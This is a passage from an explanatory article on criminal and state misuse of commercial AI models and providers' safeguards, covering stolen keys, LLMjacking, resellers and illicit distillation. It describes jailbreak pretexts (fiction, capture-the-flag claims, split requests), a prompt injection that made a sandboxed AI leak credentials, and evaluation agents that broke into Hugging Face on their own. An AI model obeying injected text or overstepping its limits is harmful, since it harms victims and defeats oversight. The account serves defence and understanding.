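# Malicious use of commercial AI models and how providers test against it

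## Misuse of commercial AI models and the safeguards against it

A commercial AI model is one that a company trains and then sells access to. Customers don't get a copy of the model. They send requests to computers run by the company or one of its cloud partners, and receive answers back. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all work this way. People use them to draft letters, write software and look things up. Some also use them to break into networks, run fake news sites, defraud people or monitor dissidents, and the companies that sell access (the providers) try to stop them.

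Providers can try to prevent misuse because requests pass through machines that they or a partner control. A provider can inspect a request, decline it, and close the account it came from. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this control.

### How people reach a model

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers several ways of using Claude. The simplest is to sign up for the chat app. Programmers also use Claude Code, a coding agent that works on their own files. Developers and businesses connect their software to the model through an API, an interface for programs, and identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that the provider also uses for billing. Others buy access from a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. People who use Claude through another company's product may not know it, because Anthropic requires the company to disclose that its chatbot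 is an AI but not which one.

How much a provider knows about who is using its model depends largely on how they access it. A chat app account usually represents one person, while a single API key may serve thousands of people, all of them customers of the developer who holds the key. In *API safeguards tools*, a help page for developers, Anthropic suggests giving each user an ID so that it can trace violations more precisely, but it lets developers decide whether to pass the IDs on.

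Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then replaced this rule with automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). The version of the policy effective 20 November 2026 brings back prior approval, but only for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. An app that only uses a model to power one of its features does not need approval.

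Chat also differs from agentic use, in which the model carries out many steps with tools between human instructions. Asked why a program crashes, a chatbot suggests a cause, while a coding agent opens the files, runs the program, changes a line and runs it again until the crash is gone. This loop is as useful to an intruder as to a programmer. Agentic use is one of the first subjects in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), and the company's current policy makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

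### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy sets out what a provider's models may do for people, and users who break it can lose their accounts. Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* and Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* both led with a new rule against sustained cruelty to the model, but the parts of the policy on misuse are much longer.

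Anthropic forbids users to break into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, write malware, or design weapons, which includes arming a drone and making a pathogen more transmissible. Users may not track people without consent or unmask anonymous people. They may not create fake personas or fake news outlets, or plant misleading material where search engines and AI systems will pick it up. Anthropic also prohibits fraud, phishing and forging documents. To protect the service itself, it bars users from returning after a ban through a new account, reselling the service without authorisation, and training other models on Claude's answers without permission.

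OpenAI and Google prohibit many of the same uses in shorter policies. OpenAI bars all political campaigning, while Anthropic has just loosened its rules. It dropped its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting but still bans deceptive targeting, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest and oldest of the three. It has no separate rule on weapons, only broader ones on violence, terrorism and illegal activity, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

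Many of these prohibitions depend on who is asking and whether they have permission. Running a script that tries common passwords against a server is routine maintenance for the person who runs the server, but an attempted break-in for someone without permission. Knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual use, and most computer security falls into this category. Anthropic therefore forbids searching for vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation, but allows it on a user's own systems or within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. This distinction is difficult for a model to apply because a request usually doesn't contain enough information to establish who owns the server.

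### One request and the layers that could stop it

Suppose someone asks a model to find weaknesses in a particular company's website login page without the company's knowledge.

The first check happens when a person opens an account. Anthropic does not serve people in unsupported regions, or certain entities headquartered in or majority-owned from those regions, and it forbids automated sign-ups and stolen payment methods. At this point the provider may have an email address, a payment method and a rough location, but it does not yet know what the person will ask for. The provider can also be wrong about who a user is, because someone using a stolen API key looks like the key's owner.

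Providers also train their models to refuse certain requests. The model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, which is an advantage of this safeguard. An hour spent discussing a contract for a security test, for example, is some evidence that a request is legitimate. But the model cannot contact the company to verify the contract, and it usually cannot see what the same person asked from another account. Attackers can therefore benefit from a plausible lie. They can also use a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A familiar jailbreak is to ask for the forbidden content as a scene in a novel.

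Providers also use classifiers, which are separate models or components that check the request or the answer and flag or block whatever falls in a forbidden area, much as a spam filter does with email. Because they are separate, a story that gets past the main model may not get past the classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes activation classifiers, which the company also added for GPT-5.6 and which work from the model's internal signals as it produces an answer. Classifiers cannot detect the user's intention, and the login-page request looks the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief. A classifier strict enough to stop the thief will therefore sometimes stop the tester.

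Providers acknowledge that their safeguards can block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic tells users that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the rules. It runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked, and approved applicants get adjusted safeguards. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. Such arrangements, generally called trusted access, move part of the decision about what to allow back to the account check, the only point where the provider can ask users who they are and expect some evidence.

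If the answer goes out anyway, later review may still catch it. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes two stages for the Gemini API. Automated systems scan usage for violations, and manual checks follow if a project keeps showing suspicious activity. Reviewers can notice what a check on a single message misses, such as that the login page was one of fifty that week. But the review may come after the break-in, and it requires records. For some business customers, the provider keeps no prompts or answers, an arrangement called zero data retention.

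A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much can depend on this layer. The operators wanted the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's models produce but do not show, so that they could train another model on it. By OpenAI's account, which Infobae reported, the activity began quietly on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts. That is about four requests per account over two days, which an ordinary account might also have sent, so the pattern was visible only across accounts. A later investigation found a related group of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI says it had completely shut down the activity by 28 July.

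The last layer of safeguards is action against the user's account. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, suspend or close the account. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, explains that Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the product or the whole Google account after repeated ones. Both Google and OpenAI hear appeals. A banned user may open another account or go to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors, the people or groups who use models for malicious ends, may use different AI models at different points in their work. Each provider then hosts only part of the operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators use findings from a case to improve classifiers and policies, and share them with governments and other partners where relevant.

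### Testing the layers

Providers look for weaknesses in their models by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems, or having others attack them, before someone malicious does. A company does the same thing on a small scale when it sends its staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Outside researchers need permission to red-team a model, even if they mean well. OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic treats jailbreaking as abuse unless it has authorised the attempt beforehand.

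Red-teaming tests whether someone can get past a model's safeguards. A separate question is how much uplift they would get, meaning how much more they could do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Someone who asks how to remove a stripped screw gets almost no uplift, because any hardware shop's website explains it. Someone who cannot program but has a working piece of software by the end of the evening gets a lot. Uplift is hard to measure because it depends on what the person would have managed without the model. A tester can compare a group given the model with a group given only a search engine, but an investigator looking back at a real crime has no second group and can only estimate the difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term for the extra harm that AI made possible, and estimates it by speed, scale and depth.

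### Harm that nobody asked for

Misuse here means harm that a person sets out to do. Models can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems and published a technical report on it in August. Because no malicious customer was involved, identity checks at sign-up and account bans did not apply, and the remedies had to lie in how OpenAI trains, confines and monitors its own agents.

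The two problems are related because a model that is better at finding security flaws is more dangerous in either case. OpenAI still treats them separately in its account of preparing Astra for release, with one set of protections against cyber abuse and another against unauthorised actions by the model.

Agentic use makes the boundary of misuse a little less clear. Anthropic describes criminals who give an agent a general goal, such as getting data out of a list of targets, and leave it to work out the steps. Often the criminals don't understand the victim's systems themselves. This is still misuse because the criminal chose the goal and the victims, however much of the work the agent did.

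### How providers report misuse

Much of what the public knows about malicious use of commercial AI models comes from the providers' own reports. OpenAI's reporting began in early 2024 with accounts that it linked to state-backed groups. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. Google's threat-intelligence group has published its own on Gemini since January 2025. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much broader one in September 2026. OpenAI now plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

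The reports are selections, and different companies select differently. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are mostly scams and covert influence operations. Anthropic's September report opens with a long run of cyberattacks, and its authors give the groups they track GTG numbers (for "Generative Threat Group"). It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm:

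- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, as the operators of the July campaign against OpenAI hoped to do. Unlike the other kinds of misuse, it has no immediate victim outside the industry. Providers have an obvious commercial reason to object. OpenAI also objects on safety grounds, arguing that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is at least plausible, because the refusals and filters belong to the original provider, and whoever trains the copy has no duty to rebuild them.

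Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical of misuse. They therefore cannot be used to estimate rates of misuse, and they exclude any misuse Anthropic did not detect. The cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic points to the cyber safeguards on these models, which may well be the reason, but it may also have failed to detect some misuse of those models.

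## How malicious users get access to commercial models

Most people can open an account with Claude or ChatGPT in a few minutes. Opening one is harder for a hacker in Russia or a fraud ring that recently lost its accounts. Anthropic does not serve Russia, China or Iran. If it detects signs of abuse, such as an account that seems to operate from one of those countries, it can require the user to verify their identity. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

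Cost is also a problem for malicious users. An agent attacking a company's network all night sends and receives far more text than a person typing questions, and API customers pay by the amount of text. The top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month per user, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report on the underground trade in AI access. Someone planning a long attack therefore wants several accounts that appear to be in permitted countries, replacements in case of a ban, and preferably someone else to pay for them.

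### False locations and false customers

The simplest way for malicious users to hide their location is a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through a server in another country. Renting a server there has the same effect. Attackers can buy either one as ordinary customers, and the model provider sees a connection from the server's location. A Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles sent its requests through a server in the United States. Anthropic found that operators of influence campaigns combined VPNs with foreign phone numbers and kept rotating their accounts.

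Traffic from a data centre can look suspicious because ordinary users rarely connect from one. Residential proxies avoid this suspicion by routing traffic through home internet connections. Anthropic traced one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, all hidden behind such proxies, to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The operators had signed up with disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards, which are card numbers without a physical card. To Anthropic, the accounts looked like thousands of unrelated small customers. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

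Identity checks make false accounts harder to open but don't prevent them all. One Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, had software that opened accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and marketplaces and completed the identity checks automatically. The criminal also lured people to fake verification pages, where they proved their identity to the real service while the criminal captured the session. The targets were not AI companies, but AI providers that ask for identification face the same tricks.

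### Resellers

Attackers who don't want to maintain false accounts can buy access from a reseller. Some resellers, known as "transfer stations", specialise in customers whom the providers refuse to serve. They keep a stock of accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, each carrying requests from an unknown number of people. The dating-app studio got its access this way, and Anthropic also found relays behind some of the biological research it investigated. Many customers probably just want a coding assistant that they can't buy in their own country, which makes malicious customers harder to identify.

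Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions. LB.ua reports that Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account, which suggests that they expect bans and have spare accounts.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that transfer stations can't make money by buying access at full price and selling it for less, so many use stolen credentials. Some also sell their customers' conversations. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save these without asking and that AI companies buy them as training data. A reseller can also cheat by delivering a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

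GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it had customers install also collected their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers as a source of discounted access. Anthropic could not have read the customers' requests, because they never reached Claude. It could only see what happened to the customers' real accounts afterwards.

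In a similar scheme, criminals set up websites that offered cheap access to several models and gave visitors programs disguised as popular tools, including Claude Code. The programs sent the victim's login to the criminals and stayed on the computer, so if the victim noticed a theft and reset the account, the programs sent the new login too.

### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

Anyone who has an API key can use it, and developers regularly leave keys where strangers can find them. Criminals search for keys in public code on GitHub, the installation files of phone apps, and containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They also steal session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in, because a valid token gives access without the password. SecurityBrief's report on a study Google published in September 2026 describes malware that has begun to collect the configuration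 files of coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

Someone who steals a customer's API key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell the key. For an attacker, though, looking like a legitimate customer may be worth more than the money. The provider sees activity from an account whose owner signed up honestly, pays the bills and may have years of harmless use behind them. Sign-up checks don't help, because the owner has already passed them. An investigator who traces an attack to the account finds the owner, who is also a victim, and closing the account cuts off the owner's own software.

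For a month in the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran an entire campaign on stolen keys. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, wrote a tool that searched public containers for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. The tool also rotated requests among the working keys, so that each owner's legitimate traffic helped to hide the hacktivist's.

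The hacktivist tracked 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software, and broke into at least 14. The agents took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of these included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with older leaks to build a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The hacktivist ran the campaign alone, and the owners of the keys unknowingly paid for the AI that did much of the work.

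GTG-50020 tried to steal API keys from companies that hold many of them. The operator had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It next targeted a company that sells AI services and had an automated sandbox, a closed-off environment for running evaluations. GTG-50020 inserted malicious instructions into the material the sandbox processed, and the AI there disclosed the credentials it could access, including the company's working API keys for several providers.

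The operator immediately switched to these keys and used them to attack both the company the keys came from and unrelated targets. A follow-on campaign tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. That figure counts targets, not successful break-ins. The speed is plausible because the operator had already found a method that worked and only had to adapt it slightly each time.

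GTG-50020 wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Outside companies that test models or belong to trusted access programmes may get restricted models before the public does, which gives thieves a reason to target them. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes, and by Anthropic's account all of them failed. Anthropic also says that the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own systems in this case. Only Anthropic can confirm that, and it has a strong interest in its being true. Anthropic does, however, openly describe how much the operator got from others.

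Criminals with other aims have also started using stolen AI keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, found a victim's AI keys during a break-in and moved their attack work onto those keys.

### LLMjacking

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach the AI models available in a victim's account, including Claude. Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs) such as Claude and ChatGPT. It calculated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). It suspected that the intruders meant to resell the access, because their tools would have let customers use an account without seeing its credentials.

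Less than two years later, people were openly reselling access. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems that their company, Pillar Security, had put online, and linked the attacks to a commercial marketplace.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, have since published the most detailed account of the trade, *The Rise of LLMJacking*. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) dates it to 2 November 2026. The report's figures are actual bills, not an estimate like Sysdig's. In some incidents, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations ran up as much as $1 million before they cut off the intruders, according to the report as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some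 Businesses Up to $1m*. Mandiant works on incidents serious enough for a company to call in specialists, so a typical theft probably costs much less.

Some groups now break into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, gateways that pool stolen credentials, meter each subscriber's use and resell the access. Mixers also hide where requests come from, and an attacker who wants cheap access to a model no longer needs to know how to steal it. In one investigation, Google watched two separate groups divide the work this way, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

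A mixer called Jet Night sold an unlimited plan, supposedly with the most advanced models, for about $60 a month. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Google concludes from this gap that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys. The gap alone would be weak evidence, since a reseller might share one flat-rate subscription among several customers or sell the customers' conversations. But Google also saw a thief supply Jet Night with one organisation's keys, which were used for more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover that bill.

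A company can become a victim without using AI itself. In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services in the cloud account were off until the intruders turned them on. The cloud provider sees a customer enabling a product and using it heavily, and bills the customer for it. The scheme is vulnerable because victims notice these bills. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google attributes them to victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys.

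Demand seems to be growing. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat-intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw a whole ecosystem. He said criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but do pay for a company's. Infor.pl also cites Google's finding that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during the year. That increase could reflect rising demand, or providers closing stolen accounts faster.

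### Access that leaves few records

Businesses ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations, to protect confidential material. Providers sell this arrangement, so a malicious customer can get it without faking anything about the account. Automated checks can still block a request when it is made, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later has no conversations to read. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the methods that research efforts associated with "state actors of concern" used to evade its controls. It now considers at least basic data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely, which would also reduce privacy for honest laboratories.

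Free services can also be useful to attackers because they leave no payment record, although the company hosting the model still sees the requests. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that some AI services accept requests from any program and ask for little or no identification, and that the main inconvenience is a limit on how fast requests can arrive. LameHug, malware that queries a model while it explores a victim's computer and steals data, used a model hosted by Hugging Face, where the free tier requires no credit card.

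Other attackers give up commercial models to avoid monitoring. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group Google links to China, runs freely downloadable models on machines it has broken into. The machines' owners pay for the electricity and computing power, and no AI provider can see how the group uses the models.

### Illicit distillation

Other AI companies may be the heaviest users of false accounts and resellers. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is standard and legitimate when a developer has permission. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without authorisation and on an industrial scale. Answers are most useful for distillation when they include the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model being trained can then imitate the method as well as the solution. Anthropic hides or summarises Claude's reasoning for this reason,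 and the companies it accuses have tried many ways to get Claude to write it out.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of running or feeding such campaigns. It gives figures for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
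| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, counting "May to July" as three full months. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average is about half of Alibaba's.

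Anthropic's reported numbers have risen steeply since its first disclosure. In February it attributed 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, and in a June letter to two US senators it attributed 28.8 million to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Part of the rise may reflect better detection. Google's published figures show an even bigger jump, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they measure different things. In February Google described a single cluster of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, as TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reported, while its September study mentions campaigns that sometimes exceeded 100 million, according to Techzine.

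These companies get access from the same sources as criminals. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic takes as a sign that one proxy network served several customers. SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax opened its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran it to collect conversations for training, which would explain why it sold only competitors' models.

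Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward nearly 300,000 requests meant for its own Kimi model to Claude over ten days. Moonshot allegedly showed users Claude's replies as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. One user, who Anthropic thinks is likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but this user reached it without evading any restrictions, and probably without knowing they were using Claude.

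Moonshot declined to comment on the allegations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Shortly before, China's Commerce Ministry had said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". The ministry was responding to the US government, not to the details in Anthropic's report, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). US agencies had accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, two days before the report came out.

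When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about thousands of fraudulent accounts. Tian's claim about Anthropic's motive is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic is preparing to go public and loses money if rivals can copy its models cheaply.

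Anthropic is in a good position to count requests to its own model, but its claims about who sent them and what the senders did with the answers depend on evidence that outsiders mostly can't examine. Some of that evidence may have come from the accused companies themselves, since SenseTime, for one, used Claude to write the software for its distillation project. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that even if every attribution is right, the figures don't show how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

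## How malicious users try to get help the model should refuse

A model may still refuse to help a malicious user who has an account. Most of the workarounds investigators have seen are simple. People lie about who they are or what the work is for. They ask for parts of a forbidden thing instead of the whole. They reword a refused request, take it to another model, or do the refused step without AI.

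### What the model can see

A malicious request can be identical to a legitimate one. For example, a conference organiser and an attacker might both ask ChatGPT to polish an email inviting a semiconductor analyst in Taiwan to speak at a conference. The attacker has made up the conference and plans to follow the invitation with a link to malware, but both users want a short, polite email that suits local customs. If they type the same request, ChatGPT can't tell them apart, because it has only their text to judge by.

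Nimmo and colleagues describe a group of Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI's investigators found in 2025. The accounts used the company's models to write emails from academic and conference personas for phishing campaigns, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. One account was reportedly opened with an email address that the same person had used to send phishing messages. An investigator can use that address to link the account to phishing, which the model can't do while polishing an email.

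OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. It says a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls in this zone. Refusing all such requests would make ChatGPT useless to ordinary people, so OpenAI's investigators look for patterns in a user's behavior rather than relying on single exchanges.

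Users who state a harmful purpose are easier to refuse, but they are probably not the most dangerous. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated, because more capable people hide their purpose. Some users may not know that their work has a harmful purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher could mislead the model while answering every question honestly.

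### Claiming a legitimate role or purpose

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a system the group had compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition for practising hacking, and Gemini gave it information that could help exploit the system. The group reused this story when asking about phishing, exploiting particular software, and web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely.

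The story works because students and security professionals often do enter these competitions and ask for help with them. Google points out that the same prompts would have been harmless from a real competitor, and Gemini had no way to check whether the user was one.

Gemini also gave safety responses to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, when it was researching custom malware. Its members said they were working on a final university project or writing a paper. They then asked for help with one of their scripts, which contained its encryption key and the address of the server that controlled their malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. A false story doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because users usually have to show the model part of a real operation to get help with it.

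Some malicious users assign a professional role to the model instead of claiming one for themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a group it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in the built-in software of TP-Link devices. Honest programmers assign such roles too, so the role doesn't show whether a user is malicious. Tangermann's *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* reports that the attackers in the espionage campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm.

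Malware can include a pretext in the prompts it sends to a model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini fixed instructions that assign the model a harmless persona and present the task as a geometry problem about the positions of buttons on a screen. The malware then taps the phone at the positions Gemini returns. The screen layout doesn't show Gemini whether the phone belongs to the person giving the instructions.

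CyberCartel, a group that has attacked businesses in Latin America since at least 2012, used pretexts on a larger scale. In October 2026 the security start-up Straiker reported that the group had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). Agents running on xAI's Grok collected information about the targets, four agents running on Claude looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation, as SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* describes.

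CyberCartel told the models that the work was academic, an internal security check, or an authorised penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Straiker considers these pretexts effective, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*. Automated security testing is a real business, and the agents' tools fit the story because CyberCartel had built its system on PentAGI, an open-source framework for such testing.

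CyberCartel targeted over 400 institutions, but how much it achieved is less certain. Business Today warns that the figure doesn't mean the group breached them all, though Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* has a headline about passwords stolen from over 400 institutions. Straiker gave no figure for successful break-ins but found a database with 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. That is about eleven records per target, which suggests a limited number of successful break-ins rather than hundreds, although the group may have kept other stolen data elsewhere.

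The Information, the news site that reported Straiker's findings, says it examined records of sensitive data from one institution, which gives some outside support to the claim that this data was stolen. Straiker is the only source for its other findings, and it sells security, so it benefits from alarming results.

A pretext can stop working once a provider discovers it. Google says it used both of the 2025 cases to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers against similar attempts. It doesn't say how many real students and competitors the stricter safeguards now block.

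### Dividing a project into harmless-looking requests

Malicious users can avoid mentioning a suspicious project by asking only for parts of it. Nimmo and colleagues report that ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer instead asked for components, such as code that watches what a user copies to the clipboard or code that sends a file to a Telegram chat. Each component has ordinary uses, and the developer probably assembled them into malware outside ChatGPT. As of October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that the models of that time gave the developer abilities unavailable from public sources.

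Anthropic saw the same approach from an Iranian developer, GTG-30006, who spread the work over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and divided them among later, smaller sessions. The results included fake login pages for stealing passwords and a surveillance program for Windows.

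The nine-out-of-ten figure is a rare example of a refusal rate from real misuse. Laboratory tests of jailbreaks routinely measure success rates, but threat reports mostly describe single cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the figure covers or give a refusal rate for the work the user divided into smaller requests. The figure therefore shows that Claude usually refused this user's openly malicious requests, but not how much protection this gave once the user stopped being open about their aims.

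Anthropic uses the name GTG-34007 for two Iranian units that built surveillance systems. Claude also responded unevenly to them, refusing explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helping when they asked for software. One unit used it to build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. A model asked to fix a fault in a browser extension can't tell from that request whose data the extension will collect.

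A project can also reach the model in harmless-looking pieces because the work is normally done that way. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-27006, used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The items included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar-cell wafers made for space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. A university could send similar emails about magnetometers, and the manager claimed they were for civilian biomedical work.

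Anthropic concludes that the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers, although it couldn't confirm this for every order. The emails presented the buyer as someone in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organisation. Because European export controls blocked direct sales, the manager looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong. The manager also automated much of a procurement clerk's job by combining Claude with agents that collected prices from online marketplaces for about 40 items per tender.

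Anthropic says that procurement is particularly hard to police because each request looks mundane. The manager's emails to suppliers did look mundane, but the same account also contained evidence of intent. Claude helped write briefings for the manager's director that cited the European controls and described the route through a third country as a way to evade them.

To divide a project deliberately, a user has to know which parts the finished product needs and how to make them work together. Many of the Russian-speaking developer's questions required a deep understanding of Windows. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets also split its work across sessions, and Anthropic says the group already had expertise in the hardware. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

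A beginner who can only describe the finished weapon or virus has to ask for it openly, and models are most likely to refuse that kind of request. Agents may make this less of an obstacle, because a system like CyberCartel's routinely divides a job among several of them. Each agent may then receive only its own part, even if nobody divided the job to hide its purpose.

### Asking again after a refusal

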